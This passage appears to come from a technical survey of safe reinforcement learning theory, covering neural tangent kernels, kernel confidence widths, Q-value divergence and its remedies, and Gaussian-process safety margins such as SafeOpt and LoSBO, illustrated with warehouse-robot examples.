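The policy, by contrast, has to be small. Both theorems assume that moving the parameters in any direction changes the action probabilities by at least some minimum amount, so the policy can have no redundant parameters. In a finite environment, a policy network with more weights than there are state-action pairs always violates this assumption. Naskar and Aggarwal give a table of action probabilities as an example that satisfies it, provided that no probability falls below a fixed floor, which means the policy always has some chance of taking each dangerous action.

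The environment must also be ergodic, meaning that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy. Even a poor policy then eventually visits every state, so these algorithms need no exploration bonus for uncertainty. This assumption fits safety problems poorly. It fails if a robot can break down permanently, or if careful driving in a warehouse keeps the robot out of some dangerous state permanently. The theorem also needs safety slack $\delta$ within the policy class, and the algorithm must know a value for $\delta$ because it caps the multiplier at $2/\delta$.

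Even when all this holds, the approximation errors remain in the bound. If $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the bound on the violation never falls below roughly 0.1 per step, or 100,000 over a million steps. The mixing time loosens the bound further because it multiplies the $1/\sqrt T$ term in Naskar and Aggarwal's proof. With a mixing time of 1,000 steps, that term is 1 after a million steps, as large as any possible violation, and reaches 0.01 only after ten billion steps.

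The critic analysis also requires, in a condition stated in the appendix, that a matrix built from the gradients be invertible. The part of this matrix that concerns the weights has one row per critic weight, but its rank cannot exceed the number of state-action pairs, which Naskar and Aggarwal take to be finite. Since the width grows with $T$, the weights eventually outnumber the pairs and the condition must fail. Limiting the analysis to the directions that the gradients span might repair this, because the updates move the weights only along those directions. But if the gradients of all state-action pairs are linearly independent, the smallest eigenvalue in that space is at most of order one over the number of pairs, and the critic bound of Satheesh and colleagues divides by the square of the corresponding constant. The bound would then depend on the number of states again, a dependence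 that function approximation was supposed to remove.

Naskar and Aggarwal report no experiments. Their theorem shows that a neural critic trained this way can match the rate of a linear one. The only advantage it shows over the linear model that the critic approximates is a richer set of fixed features.

### Confidence widths from a kernel

None of the algorithms in the last two subsections computes a confidence width. Yang and colleagues do, by carrying the optimistic algorithm of Jin and colleagues over to kernels. Their kernel version fits values by ridge regression and adds a bonus proportional to

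$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}\Big[\kappa(x,x)-k(x)^\top(G+\rho I)^{-1}k(x)\Big]^{1/2},$$

where $G$ holds the kernel between every pair of past inputs, $k(x)$ the kernel between $x$ and each of them, and $\rho$ is the ridge penalty. With $d$ ordinary features this is exactly the length $\lVert\phi\rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ used earlier. (The same formula gives the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, on which a later section builds safety margins.)

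For the ReLU kernel above with $\rho=1$, the width of every input is 0.71 before any data. As the agent observes one input repeatedly, the width for that input approaches zero, but the width for an input 60 degrees away only falls to 0.67. In the two-feature warehouse, eight trips down the side aisle cut the width of the mixed route by more than half. The ReLU kernel generalises much more cautiously than the two-feature model, and an agent that used its widths as a safety margin would have to approach unfamiliar actions in many small steps.

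The regret bound also requires a kernel form of completeness. The theorem assumes that the backup of *any* function with values between 0 and $H$ is smooth in the kernel's sense, with norm at most $R_QH$ for a fixed constant $R_Q$, although the abstract states that no extra assumptions about the environment are needed. The norm measures how large the weights on the kernel's features must be. Randomness in the environment must therefore smooth out even the most jagged function of the next state, so that its backup is a smooth function of the current state. A robot with continuous, deterministic motion violates the assumption, because a jump in the function of the next state produces a jump in the backup.

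Before every new episode, the agent in the neural version retrains a network for each step of the episode, penalizing distance from the initial weights. It uses the network's current gradients as features and adds them to a data matrix. Changing features make the elliptical potential lemma hard to apply, because the matrix's determinant might fall when the agent recomputes the matrix. But this network is so wide that its gradients hardly change, so the lemma still holds approximately.

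This version needs a lot of memory and computation. With 20 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, the network has 200,000 trainable weights, and the data matrix for each step of the episode has 40 billion entries. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible weights and that the width $m$ is much larger than the number of episodes $K$. The regret bound equals the NTK bound plus an extra term, a polynomial in $K$ and $H$ times $m^{-1/12}$. Even if that polynomial were only $\sqrt K$, keeping the extra term to 1 after 10,000 episodes would require a width of $10^{24}$.

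### Information gain

A bound that grows with the number of features is useless for a model with millions of them. Kernel theory replaces the dimension $d$ with the information gain,

$$\Gamma(K)=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_K}\tfrac12\log\det\big(I+G/\rho\big),$$

where the maximum is over all sets of $K$ inputs. With $\rho=1$ and a finite feature map, the determinant is that of the data matrix $\Lambda$. After the robot's 99 trips down the main aisle it was 100, and half its logarithm is 2.30. For $d$ features, $\Gamma$ is at most $\frac d2\log(1+K/d)$. It is therefore roughly the dimension times a logarithm.

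The widths along the agent's path sum to at most about $\sqrt{\Gamma K}$, by the same steps as in the linear case. In Yang and colleagues' proof, the multiplier $\beta$ also grows with $\Gamma$, because the error bound has to cover every value function the algorithm could produce. Their regret bound is at least of order $H^2\,\Gamma\sqrt K$. A proof in which $\beta$ did not grow with $\Gamma$ would improve this to order $\sqrt{\Gamma K}$.

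How fast $\Gamma$ grows depends on how quickly the kernel discounts fine detail. Functions on a sphere in $d$ dimensions split into patterns of increasing fineness, much as a sound splits into frequencies, with of order $j^{d-2}$ patterns at fineness $j$. The ReLU kernel has a kink where its two inputs coincide, and as a result the weight it gives to each pattern falls only as $j^{-d}$. After $K$ observations, an agent can detect a pattern if $K$ times its weight is at least about 1, which holds up to $j\approx K^{1/d}$. The number of patterns up to that fineness is of order

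$$\big(K^{1/d}\big)^{d-1}=K^{(d-1)/d}.$$

The information gain of a ReLU network thus grows almost in proportion to the data when the input has many dimensions. The agent keeps discovering finer patterns about which it knows nothing. The regret bounds then look like this, with the dependence on $H$ left out:

| Input dimension $d$ | $\Gamma$ | $\Gamma\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt{\Gamma K}$ | Extra data to halve average regret under $\sqrt{\Gamma K}$ |
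|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $K^{0.5}$ | $K^{1.0}$ | $K^{0.75}$ | 16 times |
| 5 | $K^{0.8}$ | $K^{1.3}$ | $K^{0.9}$ | about 1,000 times |
| 10 | $K^{0.9}$ | $K^{1.4}$ | $K^{0.95}$ | about a million times |
| 20 | $K^{0.95}$ | $K^{1.45}$ | $K^{0.975}$ | about $10^{12}$ times |

In two or more dimensions, a bound of the form $\Gamma\sqrt K$ grows at least as fast as $K$ for this kernel, so it doesn't guarantee that average regret falls. With 20 inputs, a modest number for a robot's joints and sensors, the better form gives a bound on average regret that falls as $K^{-0.025}$, so halving the bound takes $2^{40}$ times as much data.

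These powers describe the limit of very large $K$ and overstate the information gain at smaller $K$. For the one-layer ReLU kernel with 20 dimensions, $\rho=1$ and a million observations, adding up the contributions of all the patterns gives an information gain of at most about 35,000, compared with 500,000 from $K^{0.95}$. But even with the smaller figure, a bound of $\Gamma\sqrt K$ is worse than $K$, because $\Gamma$ is still above $\sqrt K$, which is 1,000 here.

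Smoother activations can make the weights fall faster. If they fell exponentially with $j$, a different bound by Yang and colleagues would apply. That bound grows at a rate close to $\sqrt K$, but its logarithmic factor is a problem because for 20 dimensions it is $(\log K)^{28.5}$, which is more than $10^{32}$ at a million episodes.

### Structured data and learned features

The usual defence of kernel bounds is that real data do not fill the input space. $\Gamma$ is a maximum over all possible inputs, while a robot encounters only those that its body and its warehouse allow. Suppose that 20 sensor readings are determined by three numbers, two for position and one for load. The inputs then lie on a three-dimensional surface, and the same counting argument gives $\Gamma$ of order $K^{3/4}$. Under the better form of bound, halving the average regret then takes 256 times as much data, rather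 than $10^{12}$ times as much. If only $r$ features matter, Yang and colleagues show that $\Gamma$ grows as $r\log K$, and the linear theory applies again, with $r$ as the dimension.

This defence is reasonable, and an experimenter can test it by computing $\frac12\log\det(I+G/\rho)$ for the inputs an agent visited. But with $\Gamma$ of order $K^{3/4}$, Yang and colleagues' bound still grows faster than $K$, so the structure helps only if the proof is also sharpened. A safety guarantee also has to hold when the robot meets something unusual, such as a fallen shelf or a failing sensor, and the resulting inputs may lie off the surface.

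Besides low information gain, the theorem requires the optimal values to have a moderate norm under the kernel, because $\beta$ must be at least $\sqrt2\,R_QH$. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Going Beyond Linear RL* that functions computed by ordinary neural networks can have an exponentially large norm under the NTK. For example, a trained network with a few hundred units might represent a robot's values that the lazy version of a far wider network could represent only with enormous weights.

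Huang and colleagues also show how much a learner can gain by adapting its features. Suppose the values are a polynomial of degree 4 in 20 inputs that depends on only three directions in the input space. A linear method has to treat every product of four inputs as a separate feature, so it needs on the order of $20^4=160{,}000$ samples. If transitions are deterministic, an algorithm that looks for the three directions needs on the order of $20\times3=60$. For values given by a small ReLU network, their algorithms need a number of samples polynomial in both the dimension $d$ and the width, provided that the function class is complete or the best action is better than the rest by a clear margin. If transitions are deterministic and only realizability is assumed, the number is polynomial in $d$ but exponential in the width. The linear approach needs $d$ raised to a power that grows with the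 desired accuracy. All the ReLU results require a simulator that can start from any state and action, and none of the paper's results includes a safety constraint.

A lazy network lacks this advantage because its features never change. If a deep RL agent learns a task from far fewer samples than a kernel method would need, it has probably left the lazy regime, and the guarantees for constrained neural critics no longer apply to it.

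## What measured tangent kernels reveal about trained agents

A network of any width has a tangent kernel at every stage of training, so an experimenter can measure it to check whether an agent has left the lazy regime. Most researchers who have measured it in deep RL were instead trying to explain why an agent's value estimates sometimes grow without limit.

### The kernel of a finite network

To compute the kernel, the experimenter picks $N$ state-action pairs, computes the network's gradient at each, and takes the inner product of every two gradients. These inner products form an $N\times N$ matrix $G$, the empirical tangent kernel. The matrix describes the network at one point in training, so tracking how it changes requires repeating the computation. *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025), a study of activation functions, does this every 10,000 steps on 256 observations and actions.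 For a network with 200,000 weights, 256 gradients contain about 51 million numbers, while the matrix has only 65,536 entries.

The kernel matters because Q-learning moves each estimate towards a target that contains other estimates. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, write the effect of one update on the list $Q$ of all action values as

$$Q_{\text{new}}\approx Q+\alpha\,G\,D\,(\mathcal TQ-Q).$$

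Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each pair's share of the training data, and $\mathcal TQ$ is the list of Q-learning targets. If $G$ were the identity matrix, each estimate would move towards its own target. The off-diagonal entries of $G$ spread every correction to other estimates, including those that the targets depend on.

### Two states and one eigenvalue

Suppose the warehouse robot's memory holds a single transition, from the aisle $A$ to the dock $D$, with a reward of 1. Let $a$ and $b$ be the estimated values of the two places and $u=1+\gamma b-a$ the gap between target and estimate. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ raises $a$ by $\eta\,\kappa(A,A)\,u$. It also raises $b$ by $\eta\,\kappa(D,A)\,u$, although the robot has no data from the dock. The new gap is

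$$u_{\text{new}}=(1+\eta\lambda)\,u,\qquad \lambda=\gamma\,\kappa(D,A)-\kappa(A,A).$$

In this example, $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=0.1$, $\kappa(A,A)=1$, and both estimates start at 0. If $\kappa(D,A)=0.5$, then $\lambda=-0.505$. The gap between the target and the estimate for A shrinks by about 5% per step, and the estimates for A and D settle at 1.98 and 0.99. If $\kappa(D,A)=1.5$, then $\lambda=0.485$. Each step moves the target further than the estimate for A, and after 100 steps the estimates for A and D are 233 and 350 and still rising.

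Even estimates that settle may be wrong. If the episode ends at the dock, the true values are 1 and 0. The robot needs data from the dock to find this out, and such data can also cure the divergence. With $\kappa(D,A)=1.5$ and $\kappa(D,D)=4$, adding the end of the episode to the memory turns the single number $\lambda$ into a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.485 & 2.46\\ -1.5 & -4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are about $-0.60$ and $-2.91$. Both are negative, so the estimates now converge to the correct values. For a larger dataset, the matrix is $\gamma\,G(X^*,X)-G(X,X)$, where $X$ lists the stored state-action pairs and $X^*$ lists the pairs that follow them. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the estimates diverge.

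With one transition, learning can diverge only if the gradient at the dock is longer than the gradient at the aisle, because $\kappa(D,A)$ cannot exceed the product of their lengths. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) therefore suggests giving all gradients the same length. It also notes that the instability comes from the learning method and is not an artefact of kernel theory, which is consistent with the exploding errors that Wang and colleagues found with frozen features.

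Many deep RL agents compute their targets with a target network, a copy of the weights that lags behind the current ones. This slows the divergence in the example but doesn't stop it. If the agent fits $a$ completely to each frozen target, the gap grows by a factor of $0.99\times1.5=1.485$ each time the agent refreshes the copy.

### Kernels at the start of training

Achiam and colleagues looked for conditions under which every update brings the estimates closer to the optimal values. For a constant kernel, a small enough learning rate suffices if, for every pair $i$,

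$$(1+\gamma)\sum_{j\ne i}|G_{ij}|\,\rho_j\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\,G_{ii}\,\rho_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the pair's share of the data. With $\gamma=0.99$, the weighted off-diagonal entries in a row may add up to only 1/199 of the diagonal one. For 1,000 equally frequent pairs, the average off-diagonal entry would have to be below about five millionths of the diagonal entry. Achiam and colleagues call this extremely restrictive and use it only as a guide: the less a network generalises between pairs, the more stable its training should be.

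Achiam and colleagues measured the kernels of untrained networks on 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robot tasks. The networks had one to four hidden layers of 32 to 256 units. The ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal entries tended to be largest with ReLU activations and small with sine activations. It grew with depth but showed no clear relation to width. From these measurements, they correctly predicted that sine networks would move their estimates more directly towards their targets during training. Yet TD3 generally earned less reward with sine activations, possibly because the researchers kept settings tuned for ReLU.

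They also built PreQN, an algorithm that uses no target network. It multiplies the errors in each batch by the inverse of the batch's kernel matrix, so that each estimate moves towards its own target. On five tasks with seven runs each, PreQN performed comparably to TD3 and to soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular related method. It still diverged occasionally with ReLU activations, because the inverse cancels generalisation only within a batch.

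### Predicting when estimates explode

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, tracked the kernel during training. Their agents learned only from fixed datasets of simulated robot behaviour and had no target network or other safeguard. In every environment they tried, the kernel changed at first and then settled in *direction*, meaning that its entries kept roughly the same proportions to one another. The actions that the network rated highest also stopped changing. From then on, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix above should determine whether the estimates diverge.

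In the experiments, raising the discount factor raised the eigenvalue, and the runs with a positive eigenvalue were the ones whose estimates eventually passed a million. Within a run, the eigenvalue surged at the same time as the estimates, so using it as a warning would require recomputing it throughout training.

They even predicted the step at which a two-layer network would fail. Doubling all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by four, and its kernel also by four. Once the weights grow in a fixed direction, the kernel grows in proportion to the estimates. The growth rate of the gap is then proportional to the gap itself, so

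$$\frac{du}{dt}\propto u^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1u \text{ falls along a straight line.}$$

Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run, $1/u\approx0.87-0.00144\,t$. The line reaches zero at about step 605, and the network's outputs did stop being valid numbers around then. On this line the gap $u$ is 4.5 at step 450, 6.7 at step 500 and 167 at step 600. The forecast worked because it allowed for a growing kernel. A constant kernel would have multiplied the gap by the same factor at every step, taking it from 6.7 at step 500 to only about 15 by step 600.

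The precise timing holds for plain gradient descent with very small steps. For Adam, which practitioners use more often, the theory predicts growth proportional to time raised to the power of the number of layers, and growth in three-layer networks was indeed cubic. Yue and colleagues could not explain why the kernel's direction settles. They also say their analysis does not cover agents that keep collecting data, such as a robot that learns on the job, because new transitions disturb the direction.

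### Layer normalisation as a remedy

The kernel also suggests the source of the divergence. In an ordinary two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units, Yue and colleagues found that a training step at the input $(0.1, 0.2)$ moved the estimate at the distant point $(4,4)$ about 4.5 times as much as the estimate at the input itself. In the two-state example, that corresponds to $\kappa(D,A)=4.5$. The estimated values of extreme actions therefore rise fastest, the agent comes to prefer those actions, and their inflated values enter the targets.

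For each input, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) rescales the signals in a layer to have mean zero and a fixed spread. With LayerNorm, the kernel peaked at the training input and declined with distance from it. On a dataset from a simulated walking robot, LayerNorm kept both the eigenvalue and TD3's estimates under control, while dropout and weight decay, two common regularisers, did not.

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, proved that LayerNorm with a small penalty on the weights makes learning converge without a target network. The main step is short. Let $\phi$ be the inputs to the final layer, $x'$ the pair that follows $x$, and $v$ any direction in the space of final-layer weights. Write $p=\langle v,\phi(x)\rangle$ and $q=\langle v,\phi(x')\rangle$. Learning is stable if the average of $\gamma pq-p^2$ is negative for every $v$.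 Completing the square gives

$$\gamma pq-p^2\;\le\;\frac{\gamma^2q^2}{4}\;\le\;\frac{\gamma^2}{4}\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

The last inequality holds because LayerNorm limits the length of $\phi(x')$ to 1. Without it, $q$ could be arbitrarily large at pairs missing from the data. With $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is $0.245\lVert v\rVert^2$, so a penalty slightly stronger than that guarantees stability in these directions. The terms for the other weights and for the network's curvature vanish as the width grows.

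The penalty can be necessary even when all features have the same length. Suppose two states lead to the same successor, all three feature vectors have length 1, and the two states' vectors lie 60 degrees to either side of the successor's. In the successor's direction, $q=1$ and $p=0.5$, so $\gamma pq-p^2=0.245$, almost exactly the bound, and the estimates diverge without the penalty.

This result depends on the normalised length, and the argument applies to whatever weights the network currently has. Gallici and colleagues point out that near-linearity in wide networks cannot explain the result, because linear models diverge too. However, their theorem does not specify how wide the network must be, assumes that the data come from an unchanging distribution, and does not rule out estimates converging to wrong values.

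In practice, LayerNorm alone was usually enough. Gallici and colleagues needed the penalty only in Baird's counterexample, a small problem built to make Q-learning diverge, and even there the stability came mostly from LayerNorm. Their agent, PQN, has neither a target network nor a large memory of past experience. It reached human level on 40 of 57 Atari games and fell short mainly on those that are hard to explore, because, like DQN, it explores by taking random actions.

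Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, tested the remedy on agents that collect their own data. They trained SAC on a simulated walking robot with four updates per environment step and 2,048 units per hidden layer, and stopped any run whose loss or value estimates exploded. Below, "online" results are theirs and "offline" results are from Yue and colleagues.

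| Setting | Without LayerNorm | With LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, CQL on 1% of the data, total score on nine tasks | 50 | 300 |
| Offline, TD3+BC on 1% of the data, total score on nine tasks | 70 | 228 |
| Online, SAC runs stopped for divergence | 17 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Online, median return where neither version diverged | 251.7 | 84.8 |

CQL and TD3+BC are methods for learning from fixed datasets. With the full datasets, LayerNorm made little difference to the offline scores. In the online test, it removed the divergence but reduced the return by two thirds. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for a network that estimates cost, but a stable estimate isn't necessarily accurate.

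The online experiments also suggest that width alone does not make training stable. With 16 updates per step, all ten runs of the wide networks diverged, while none of the 24 runs of 256-unit networks did. However, the smaller networks also used smaller batches and ran for only 40,000 steps.

### Infinite width with changing data

The usual kernel analysis assumes one fixed dataset, whereas an agent's data change as it learns. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, solve the dynamics of an infinitely wide ReLU network that trains on a sequence of batches. While the batch $X$ and its targets $y$ stay fixed,

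$$Q_t(X)-y=e^{-tG}\,\big(Q_0(X)-y\big).$$

$G$ has only positive eigenvalues, so the gap shrinks. When a new batch arrives, the solution continues from the current estimates with the same kernel. Frozen targets thus rule out divergence *within* a batch, but errors can still grow from one target refresh to the next, as in the two-state example, and the formula does not bound that growth.

St-Arnaud and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and tested it on DoorKey, a deterministic grid in which the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach its goal. They added rewards for intermediate steps. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived and then fell back to near zero. They had to restart the step-size schedule each time to prevent collapse.

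An optimisation program also used the formula for exploration, searching all valid state-action pairs for those with extreme predicted values and adding them to the agent's memory. After 1,000 learning steps on an $8\times8$ grid, this raised DQN's average score from 0.0 to 0.10, and that of a variant with softer value backups from 0.74 to 1.02, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.22. The program needs a complete description of which states are valid, and it uses rewards from pairs the agent hasn't reached, which is much like having a simulator that can start anywhere.

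This experiment shows that a constant-kernel model can keep up with changing data on a small grid. It isn't evidence that a real network's kernel stays constant, because St-Arnaud and colleagues fix the kernel by construction and don't measure the kernel of any finite network.

### How far the kernel moves

An experimenter can forecast divergence from the current kernel alone, but the regret and violation theorems for neural networks assume that the kernel stays close to its initial value throughout training. A successful forecast is not evidence that this assumption holds. If $\kappa(D,A)$ in the two-state example rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training, an experimenter would correctly predict divergence from the current kernel but wrongly predict from the initial one that the estimates will converge.

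*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports drift of this kind in networks whose policies can collapse during reinforcement learning. In one network, the kernel of an input with itself grew 28- to 245-fold within a few epochs, while in others it changed by a factor of at most 2.2 over eight epochs. Predictions from the initial kernel tended to underestimate the risk of collapse.

Drift on the larger scale would make a safety margin too small. Before an agent has any data, the confidence width at an input is proportional to the square root of the kernel of that input with itself. If the kernel of a cost network grew 28- to 245-fold, a width computed from the initial kernel would be about 5 to 16 times smaller than one computed from the current kernel, and the pessimistic check would pass actions it should reject.

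Training can also reduce the kernel's rank. At random initial weights, the kernel matrix of a sufficiently wide network almost certainly has full rank, so the network can fit any targets on its data. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, observe that this guarantee holds only for a deep RL agent's first round of training. Each later round has new data and targets but starts from the previous round's final weights, where the kernel may have lost rank. They connect this to loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. Naskar and Aggarwal's critic networks avoid the problem because they always restart from the initial weights.

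The measurements are less clear-cut than the theory. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a degenerate tangent kernel as one of several proposed causes of plasticity loss, alongside inactive units and diverging values. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked the kernel's effective rank through sequences of tasks. On one set of grid tasks, the rank changed with the size of the room, because a random walk in a larger room came across fewer distinct views. A drop in rank may therefore reflect the inputs rather than damage to the network. Bu and colleagues found networks that kept learning even with more than three quarters of their units inactive.

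The best evidence that kernels can stay nearly constant during training comes from language models. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied four models that others had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. They compared each model's output probabilities with those of its linear approximation around the weights it had before fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 for identical probabilities) was between 0.04 and 0.13. For two models fine-tuned on worked examples instead, it was 12.7 and 17.9. In a separate test on 256 samples, reinforcement learning barely changed the kernel.

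These models come closer to the lazy regime than most deep RL agents do, and their gradients before fine-tuning could in principle serve as a known feature map. But they start from pre-trained weights, while the theorems assume random ones. The test also covers only the policy's outputs, so it doesn't show whether value backups are linear in those gradients, as the regret proofs assume.

Staying close to the initial features also limited what the models learned. Reinforcement learning mainly improved their performance on problems they could already handle. After 512 steps of training on easy problems, the share of OlympiadBench mathematics problems that one model solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 68.8% to 66.4%. Training on hard problems raised it to 69.9%. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, the model solved more of the problems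 it previously couldn't, but it could no longer solve some easier ones, and the linear approximation became less accurate.

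## Safety margins from kernels, Gaussian processes and ensembles

A kernel that changes during training is a poor basis for a safety margin. Engineers who wanted a provable margin have mostly chosen a kernel by hand and kept it fixed, in a model called a Gaussian process. They have tuned real robots this way. The proof depends on an upper limit for a quantity that engineers can rarely estimate, and deep RL agents that use the idea usually omit this limit.

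### Estimates and widths from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel $\kappa(x,x')$, which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs should resemble each other. The process then treats the values at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal, with the kernel as their covariance. After measurements $y$ with noise variance $\rho$, the value at a new input $x$ is again normally distributed, with mean and variance

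$$\mu(x)=k(x)^\top(G+\rho I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=\kappa(x,x)-k(x)^\top(G+\rho I)^{-1}k(x).$$

The mean is the estimate. $G$ and $k(x)$ contain the same kernel values as in the exploration bonus of Yang and colleagues, and $\sigma(x)$ equals the width from that bonus up to a constant factor.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to choose a speed. Let $x$ be the extra speed, in metres per second, above one that is certainly safe. Let $f(x)$ be the distance, in metres, by which the robot stops short of a person who steps into its path. A negative value means a collision. The kernel is $\kappa(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, and the robot has measured $f(0)=1.00$ without noise. At $x=0.5$, $\kappa(0.5,0)=0.88$, so the estimate is 0.88 and $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{1-0.88^2}=0.47$. At $x=2$, the estimate drops to 0.14 and $\sigma$ rises to 0.99, almost as large as before the robot had any data.

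### How SafeOpt expands a safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used these widths to look for the best choice without trying an unsafe one. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, needs at least one choice that is safe from the start, a threshold $h$ that $f$ must not fall below, and a limit $L$ on how steeply $f$ can change. Each round has four steps:

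1. Compute a lower limit $\mu-\beta\sigma$ and an upper limit $\mu+\beta\sigma$ for every choice, and keep the tightest limits found so far.
2. Certify a new choice $x'$ if the lower limit at some certified $x$, minus $L$ times the distance from $x$ to $x'$, is still at least $h$.
3. Among the certified choices, pick out those that might be the best and those that might help to certify others.
4. Try the one with the widest gap between its limits.

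With probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt never tries a choice below the threshold, and it eventually finds one within $\varepsilon$ of the best it could have reached safely. It can't cross an unsafe region to reach a safe one on the other side. For example, if a machine runs safely at low and high speeds but shakes itself apart in between, a search that starts at low speeds stays there.

Everything depends on the multiplier $\beta$, which has to be large enough that $|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x)$ for every choice in every round. In the original paper the multiplier is the square root of

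$$2B+300\,\Gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $\Gamma_t$ is the information gain after $t$ measurements and $B$ is an upper limit on the *squared* norm of $f$ under the kernel. For a norm of 10, an information gain of 5, 20 measurements and $\delta=0.01$, this gives a multiplier of about 810. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe a tighter bound from 2017 that most analyses now use:

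$$\beta_t=B+R\sqrt{2\big(\Gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $B$ is an upper bound on the norm itself and $R$ is the size of the noise. With $R=0.1$ and the other figures unchanged, the multiplier is about 10.5, and the norm accounts for 10 of that.

The bound applies to any function $f$ whose norm stays within the assumed limit, so $f$ need not be a random draw from the Gaussian process. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends SafeOpt to several constraints for use on robots, points out that even an adversary could choose $f$ within this limit. The guarantee no longer holds if the norm of $f$ exceeds the limit.

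### A norm limit that is too small

Without noise, the second term disappears and the multiplier is just $B$, because the estimate's error is at most the norm of $f$ times $\sigma(x)$, again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Here $\sigma(x)$ measures how much of the kernel at $x$ the data leave undetermined.

For a function built by adding up kernels, $f=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\kappa(\cdot,x_i)$, the squared norm is $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\kappa(x_i,x_j)$. Let the robot's true stopping distance be

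$$f(x)=3\,\kappa(x,0)-3.3\,\kappa(x,1).$$

Its squared norm is $9+10.89-12.01=7.88$, so the norm is 2.81. The function matches the measured value of 1.00 at $x=0$, reaches zero at $x=0.40$, and is $-0.26$ at $x=0.5$.

A version of SafeOpt that is popular in robotics leaves out the slope limit $L$ and certifies a speed whenever $\mu-\beta\sigma$ is at least the threshold, here zero. After the single measurement, it reaches these verdicts:

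| Assumed norm limit | Width at 0.5 | Lower limit at 0.5 | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (too small) | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 2.81 (correct) | 1.32 | −0.44 | 0.35 |
| 10 (too large) | 4.70 | −3.82 | 0.10 |

With the limit of 1.5, the algorithm certifies speeds at which the robot would hit someone. The limit can't be ruled out from the first measurement, because a function with a norm of only 1 would also fit it. If the robot then tries $x=0.5$ and measures $-0.26$, the smallest norm that fits both measurements is 2.63, which proves the limit wrong, but only after the collision. Measurements can give only a lower bound on the norm, because the function could take any value at inputs the robot has not tried.

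### Guessed multipliers

Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier SafeOpt implementation that computed the theoretical multiplier. Published versions set it to 2, 3 or 4 instead. Engineers can sometimes find a workable value by trial and error, but that risks failures, and SafeOpt is meant for problems in which even one failure is unacceptable.

To measure what is lost by guessing, they generated 100 one-dimensional functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version 10,000 times on each function. Performance below is the function's value at the final choice minus the safety threshold, as a share of the largest possible difference.

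| Version | Never started | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier guessed as 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

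The average in the second row is misleading because the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. On average, 0.859% of runs had a violation, which is within the 1% target, but on the worst function more than one run in eight did.

Safe settings can also prevent runs from starting. Even with exactly the right norm, nearly a third of the runs never started, and doubling the limit to be cautious raised that to two thirds. An engineer who does not know the norm therefore can't simply pick a huge limit.

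### Replacing the norm limit

LoSBO, in the last row, is the repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It keeps the Gaussian process for deciding what to try next but takes it out of the safety check. After measuring $y$ at $x$, with noise that never exceeds $E$, it certifies $x'$ if

$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ge h.$$

If $L$ and $E$ are correct, this is safe with certainty, rather than with high probability, for any multiplier and any kernel. In the example, the clearance falls by at most 2.8 metres for each extra metre per second. From a measured clearance of 1.00 metres, the robot may go up to $x=0.36$. There it measures a clearance of 0.13 metres and may continue to $x=0.40$, just short of the true limit.

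An engineer still has to know the slope limit in advance, since estimating it from data would require trials that are already safe. In the experiments, the researchers computed it from the true function and added 10%. A slope is easier to specify than the norm because it has a physical meaning. Someone who knows a robot's brakes can say how much an extra metre per second might reduce clearance, whereas the norm depends on the kernel and has no familiar physical units. There is no proof that LoSBO explores well, although it did in these tests.

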